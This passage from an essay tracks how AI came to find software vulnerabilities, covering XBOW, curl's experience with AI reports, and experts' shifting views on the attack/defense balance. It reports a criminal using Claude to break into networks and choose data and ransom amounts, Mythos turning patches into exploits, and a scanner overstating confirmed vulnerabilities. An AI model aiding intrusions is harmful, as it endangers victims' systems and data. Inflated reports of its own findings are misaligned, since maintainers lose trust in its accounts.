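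The planted flaws are the weakest part of the evidence from AIxCC, because the organizers knew that each could be triggered and supplied the test programs for reaching it. The systems also found 18 or 25 real flaws, which partly answers this objection, but that is a small number for seven systems searching 54 million lines of code.

### XBOW

The startup XBOW tested its system of the same name on live websites without access to their source code. It entered the system in programs on HackerOne, a platform where organizations invite outsiders to report vulnerabilities. In June 2025 the company announced that XBOW was first on HackerOne's US leaderboard, ahead of thousands of human researchers. In August, Waisman (2025) reported in *XBOW on HackerOne* that the system had also come first on the global leaderboard for the second quarter of the year.

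XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gave the number of reports as nearly 1,060 and listed what had become of most of them:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Fixed by the organization | 130 |
| Accepted but not fixed | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative (noted, but not treated as a flaw to fix) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

These figures contradict the same post's statement that the owners had confirmed every submission as a real security issue. The owners had accepted 433, about two-fifths of the submissions. A duplicate report may still be correct, and XBOW said that many of the "informative" reports concerned types of flaw that a program's rules excluded.

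Most of the 303 accepted but unfixed reports went to vulnerability disclosure programs, which take reports but generally pay nothing. XBOW did not publish the exact share of unpaid programs. That share matters because programs that pay tend to attract more human competition, so their easier flaws are more likely to have been found already.

The leaderboard ranks researchers by reputation points, which depend on both the number and the difficulty of the flaws they report, so someone can climb it with many modest finds. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins said that XBOW had done this. He put its score at around 17, apparently on HackerOne's 50-point scale for impact, and said that such tools excelled in volume but not yet in "business impact". XBOW's own figures are somewhat more favorable. Over 90 days,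 program owners rated 296 of its 885 classified reports high or critical. The system also found a previously unknown flaw, affecting more than 2,000 machines, in a remote-access product from the security company Palo Alto Networks.

A second complaint was that a company with investors and a staff of engineers should not compete with individuals. HackerOne responded by splitting the bounty rankings into separate rankings for companies and individuals.

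XBOW called the system fully autonomous, which is accurate for the search itself, but people helped interpret each program's rules and chose the targets. They also reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. Engineers stepped in when a task took more than 100 attempts. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that running the system cost more than it earned.

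False alarms have long made automated scanners tiresome to use. To filter them out, XBOW sent every suspected flaw to a "validator", which was either another language model or a small program written for that type of flaw. If the suspected flaw would let an attacker run a script on a web page, for example, the validator opened the page in a browser and checked whether the script ran. De Moor put the remaining false-positive rate at 0 to 10%, depending on the type of flaw.

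Casey Ellis, founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, objected that the flaws XBOW found, though they varied widely in impact, were all relatively easy to test for and for a program to confirm. The objection is fair, but the internet has a great many such flaws. In early 2024 the Illinois group's agent had found almost nothing on live websites.

### From finding flaws to attacking

By August 2025 it was hard to deny that AI could find unknown flaws in real software. The evidence was strongest where a computer could check the result, as one would expect from CSET's argument about measurable objectives. It was much weaker for flaws that no crash or test reveals. Prins gave the example of a loophole in a company's workflow, which one can recognize only by understanding what the workflow is for. No one had shown that AI found flaws more cheaply than a good fuzzer or a skilled person.

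None of the four demonstrations was an attack. Naptime, Big Sleep and AIxCC ended with a crash or similar proof of a flaw on a computer the researchers controlled. XBOW came closest because it worked from outside on systems in use, but it had permission and its task ended with a report. No system had to move from one machine to another, decide what was worth stealing, or stay hidden from defenders trying to remove it.

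The demonstrations also concentrated on new flaws, while Xiao and colleagues noted that much of the harm in practice comes from flaws that are already public. But Google later reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google thought it might have stopped the attack by finding the exploit first.

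## Who changed position, who did not, and on which claim?

By late 2025 many people in security were saying that AI had changed their minds. The best evidence of a change is a pair of dated statements about the same claim, one from before and one from after, but few people have left both. Someone who claims to be a former skeptic may remember correctly, but the claim also makes the new opinion more persuasive, and many of those who make it work for AI companies or sponsored the contests they praise. Repeated surveys could show how many experts changed their minds, but Mirsky and colleagues surveyed their 22 experts only once, in 2021. Public statements can show which evidence persuaded particular people, but they are a poor guide to how common a view is.

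### Daniel Stenberg and curl

Daniel Stenberg's change of position is the best documented. He is the lead developer of curl, a program that runs on billions of phones, cars and servers. He and a few colleagues assess every security report outsiders send to the project, so over the years he has been commenting on the same kind of evidence about the same program.

On 6 May 2025 he wrote, "We still have not seen a single valid security report done with AI help." He said he would ban anyone who sent "AI slop", his term for plausible but false reports. One report that month described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol, and included debugger output. According to *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026), the function named in the report did not exist and the debugger output was fake.

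In August Google's Big Sleep team reported a real vulnerability in curl. Stenberg's blog post *A new breed of analyzers* described it as the first report to curl that seemed to have used AI to identify a security problem correctly, though he couldn't tell how much of the work people had done. In September the researcher Joshua Rogers sent the curl team more than 200 possible problems, most of which he had found with ZeroPath, an AI code analyzer. The team fixed about 50 of them.

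This surprised Stenberg, because the project already ran several conventional analyzers and a fuzzer and dealt with every warning they gave. He thought the main reason was that the AI tools read all the source code, including parts that other tools had barely touched. Conventional analyzers need a working build of the program, and people can build curl in too many ways for anyone to check them all. The AI tools could also compare the code with what it was supposed to do. One found, for example, that curl's code for telnet, an old protocol for logging in to remote computers, broke that protocol's rules.

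Even so, Stenberg wrote, "I don't consider this new tooling a revolution." Most of the 50 were small bugs, and curl normally fixes several hundred per release. He added that he might be speaking too early. The findings also fitted his suspicion, stated in January 2024 and quoted in Willison (2026), that such tools would become much more useful if an intelligent person checked the results. He had changed his mind about what the tools had achieved, but he had never said that they could not work.

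The false reports continued for a while. Stenberg told an audience in early 2026 that the share of reports describing a real vulnerability had fallen from about one in six to one in 20 or 30. Curl ended its bug bounty in January because of the false reports. Around March, the reports became good. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), he wrote that they were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and that their quality was higher than ever. By October, he wrote on his blog that false reports were practically gone and that every one of the hundreds of recent reports had involved AI. By November, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year, compared with 188 published in its entire history up to May.

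Stenberg still distrusts what AI companies say about their products. When someone scanned curl for him with Claude Mythos Preview, the scan reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. His team accepted one, which was low severity, and he called the excitement about Mythos mainly marketing. In the same post, he wrote that AI analyzers in general were significantly better than any traditional ones.

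In November Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 more vulnerability reports. Stenberg said that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The patch suggested in the last report would have created the flaw that the report warned about. The scanner had therefore found something worth fixing in 41 of the 45 cases, but it was poor at distinguishing security risks from ordinary bugs. Curl had recently raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability, which explains some of the difference between the number reported and the number confirmed. Maintainers still need to check a company's count of the vulnerabilities its model has found.

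### The people who build the tools

Kathleen Fisher, who headed the DARPA office responsible for the AI Cyber Challenge, said in a September 2025 podcast, DARPA's *AIxCC*, that the contestants had begun as skeptics and had expected traditional program analysis to win. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* also reported that some contestants had been skeptical at first, but did not name them.

Tyler Nighswander comes closest to a named example of someone who changed position. He was on the team that won in 2016 and led Theori, which came third in 2025. On the podcast, he described "a massive shift in what I think is possible". But he also said that his team had been fairly confident from the start about finding planted flaws, and that finding real ones surprised them. All of this is recollection, and much of it comes from the agency that paid for the contest, so it is weaker evidence than Stenberg's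 record.

The contestants also drew different lessons. Nighswander told reporters that Theori's system would still work without its non-AI parts. Taesoo Kim, whose Team Atlanta won, told The Record that "giving up on traditional tools is not the way to go." The later analysis he helped write found that fuzzers alone could have caught over half of the planted flaws, which supports his view and means that contestants who expected the older methods to do well were partly right.

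Michael Brown of Trail of Bits, the runner-up, also said on the podcast that AI had finally shifted the balance back toward defenders, as long promised. Brown had worked on AI for security for about seven years, so he was not a recent convert. The contest gives his claim limited support because it had no attackers and nobody had to install a patch on a user's computer.

In March 2025, Nicholas Carlini, who researches the security of machine learning, wrote in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"* (Carlini, 2025), "I was wrong. I have changed my mind." From about 2018 to 2021, he had considered language models fun toys with no practical use and thought that a system trained to predict the next word could never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He changed his mind partly because the models became very useful in his own work.

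In the post, Carlini wrote about language models in general and made no claim about hacking. He thought they might outperform human experts at most cognitive work within five years, or might soon stop improving much. He joined Anthropic the following week. *fun toys* (2026), a blogger's account of his change of mind, notes that by June 2025 he was giving a keynote on how language models could enable harm at scale. At a security conference in 2026, he said the newest models could find zero-days in large programs that people had tested for decades. That is a strong statement of the first claim, but his earlier skepticism was about something broader.

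Thomas Ptacek, another security researcher, wrote in *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026) that this work suited the models well because an exploit either works or fails, and an agent will keep searching for as long as someone tells it to. This fits CSET's argument about measurable objectives.

It is unclear whether Chris Rohlf has revised his 2024 criticism of the Illinois experiments, but his belief that AI helps defenders more has won over others. One is Joshua Saxe, who credited Rohlf in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* with convincing him of the basic argument over several years. Saxe compared AI models with Metasploit, fuzzing and Kali Linux, a free collection of hacking tools. He argued that people had feared each of these, but that each had turned out to benefit defenders. The comparison is reasonable for finding bugs but less convincing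 for exploits, because a fuzzer only produces a crash, which someone with rare skills must then turn into an attack, whereas Mythos can do that step itself.

### Bruce Schneier on the balance

Schneier seems to have reversed himself twice. In 2018, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance*, he wrote that AI could "tip the scales more toward defense". He reasoned that computers already gave attackers speed and scale, while defenders still relied on slow and easily bored people to tell real attacks from false alarms, so automating that human work should help defenders more. He repeated the prediction in a 2022 keynote, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#RSAC*, saying that software companies would use AI to find flaws in their own code and fix them before release. But he warned that the transition would be dangerous because attackers would have the advantage on old code.

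In October 2025 he sounded far more alarmed. With the security specialists Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, he wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that attackers had long had the advantage and that new developments "threaten to tip the scales completely". They wrote that defenders could no longer assume they would have time to install a patch before someone exploited the flaw.

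Some of the evidence in that essay was weaker than it sounded. The essay presented flaws planted for the AI Cyber Challenge as new vulnerabilities, and it counted every report XBOW had sent, although the owners had not accepted most of them. Its better evidence was Anthropic's August report that a criminal had used its model Claude to break into networks, choose which data to steal and decide how much money to demand. CSET had thought such choices were hard to automate. The account comes from Claude's developer, but it describes a real attacker and victims.

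By April 2026 Schneier was closer to his old position. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), he and Barath Raghavan asked which side AI would favor and answered, "The defense eventually, probably", though they thought a few years of constant hacks might come first. His long-run forecast was much the same as in 2018, and he had not withdrawn it in the 2025 essay, which also described a possible future in which networks repair themselves. But he had become more concerned about the transition, which he had already called dangerous in 2022.

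He moved further on what AI could do. In 2022 he said that AI hackers were "not that good yet" but would eventually surpass people. In a 2025 essay, he and his co-authors wrote that AI hackers sometimes surpassed even elite human hackers, and that this had happened faster than most people had expected.

### Policy analysts and those who did not move

Ben Buchanan led the 2020 CSET report, which found that most attackers had no obvious need for machine learning. In 2026, on ChinaTalk's podcast *Mythos and National Power*, he recalled concluding in 2019 and 2020 that AI could, at least in theory, help at every step of an attack. He said this conclusion was now "far more robust". He cited a test in which Mythos carried out a simulated network attack that would have taken a person ten hours.

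Buchanan's summary leaves out the CSET report's doubts about the near term. He has not contradicted the report, though, because it had allowed for such a change. CSET had taken no position on the balance between attackers and defenders, but Buchanan now said that releasing Mythos to everyone would clearly benefit attackers in the near term. He advises Anthropic, which was restricting access to Mythos at the time.

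Buchanan has not changed his view of what states can achieve by hacking. As an academic, he argued that cyber operations are useful for quietly gathering information and preparing for later action, but much less useful for openly threatening an opponent. He said that Mythos does not change this, because a government with such a tool would want to keep it secret so that nobody looked for the flaws it used.

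He did think automation could make destructive attacks more powerful, as it had for the NotPetya malware. But one of his examples is less encouraging for attackers. Russian hackers caused a blackout in Ukraine by hand in 2015. When they tried again a year later with an automated program, they made mistakes and cut the power for about an hour.

Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official who appeared on the same podcast, suggested that AI might help intruders most with staying hidden, by learning what normal activity looks like and blending in. CSET had doubted that intruders would have enough data for this, but Sulmeyer was describing an intruder already inside the network who could observe its traffic. He offered no test results, and the question remains open.

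Other specialists accepted the first claim but little else. In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, Justin Elze (2026) of the consultancy TrustedSec wrote that Mythos was very good at finding bugs and useful for developing exploits, but complained that the excitement had made half the industry forget how organizations actually get compromised. By contrast, the think tank IAPS urged governments in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action. The two positions are compatible, since AI can be an urgent new danger while most intrusions still begin in familiar ways.

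| Who | Earlier view | Later view | Claim affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stenberg, software maintainer | May 2025: no valid AI-assisted report so far | 2026: a flood of good ones | Finding vulnerabilities |
| AI Cyber Challenge contestants | Skeptical, but only by later accounts | 2025: AI added a great deal | Finding and patching vulnerabilities |
| Carlini, researcher | 2018–2021: language models are toys | 2025: "I was wrong"; 2026: they find zero-days | Finding vulnerabilities, though his earlier doubt was more general |
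| Schneier, security writer | 2018 and 2022: AI will favor defense | 2025: it may tip toward attackers; 2026: defense eventually | The balance, mainly in the short term |
| Buchanan, policy analyst | 2020: most attackers have no obvious need for it | 2026: it can transform the kill chain | Carrying out attacks, and the short-term balance |
| Rohlf, security specialist | 2024: AI helps defenders far more | No known change | The balance |

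### The balance in 2026

Schneier is not alone in expecting a bad few years for defenders followed by better ones. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, predicts the same for the discovery of zero-days. It may seem odd that one technology could favor each side in turn, but a simple calculation shows how. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders search it independently, and the defenders fix whatever they find. The attackers are then left with:

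usable flaws = 100 × share attackers find × (1 − share defenders find)

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search for them independently. If each side finds 5% of the flaws, attackers have about five they can use. If each finds 50%, attackers have 25. If each finds 95%, the number falls back to about five, because defenders have already fixed nearly all the flaws. Equal progress on both sides therefore hurts defenders at first and helps them later. Defenders may still be at risk at 95%, because an attacker may need only one flaw.

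The calculation assumes that a fix reaches the user. On a device that never receives patches, defenders' discoveries do not help, and the attackers' total rises from five to 50 to 95. Schneier and Raghavan therefore separated systems by how easily their owners can patch them. They were optimistic about phones, browsers and large internet services, and worried about cars, electrical transformers and old banking systems. For equipment that nobody can patch, they recommended the old remedy of a strict firewall between the device and the internet.

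It also assumes the two sides search independently. If they use similar models, they will often find the same flaws, which helps whoever searches first. Stenberg thought someone else would probably have found the same problems if Anthropic had not sent him the 45 reports. Project Glasswing was meant to give defenders a head start. Through the program, Anthropic offered Mythos to selected organizations (roughly 50, according to Schneier's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*) before similar models became widely available.

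The LessWrong essay treats exploitation separately from discovery and concludes that, with one exception, AI exploitation favors attackers. Mythos turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship model produced two. Attackers can also learn where to look from a published patch, as Xiao and colleagues showed when Mythos built working exploits from Firefox patches. They can then use any flaw that defenders fix against people who have not yet updated. Firefox users usually get updates quickly, but hospitals do not. Jennifer Roberts, an official at ARPA-H, the US health research agency that co-funded the AI Cyber Challenge, told reporters in 2025 that health care took an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors.

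Someone has to write each patch, even where patches spread quickly. In early 2026 Stenberg said that AI-proposed patches were never good. By November a few from Anthropic's scanner were almost exactly what curl needed, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. In May he was spending nearly all his working time on security reports, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. Curl has several maintainers, some of them paid to work full time, while Stenberg estimates that the median open-source project has only one, often a volunteer.
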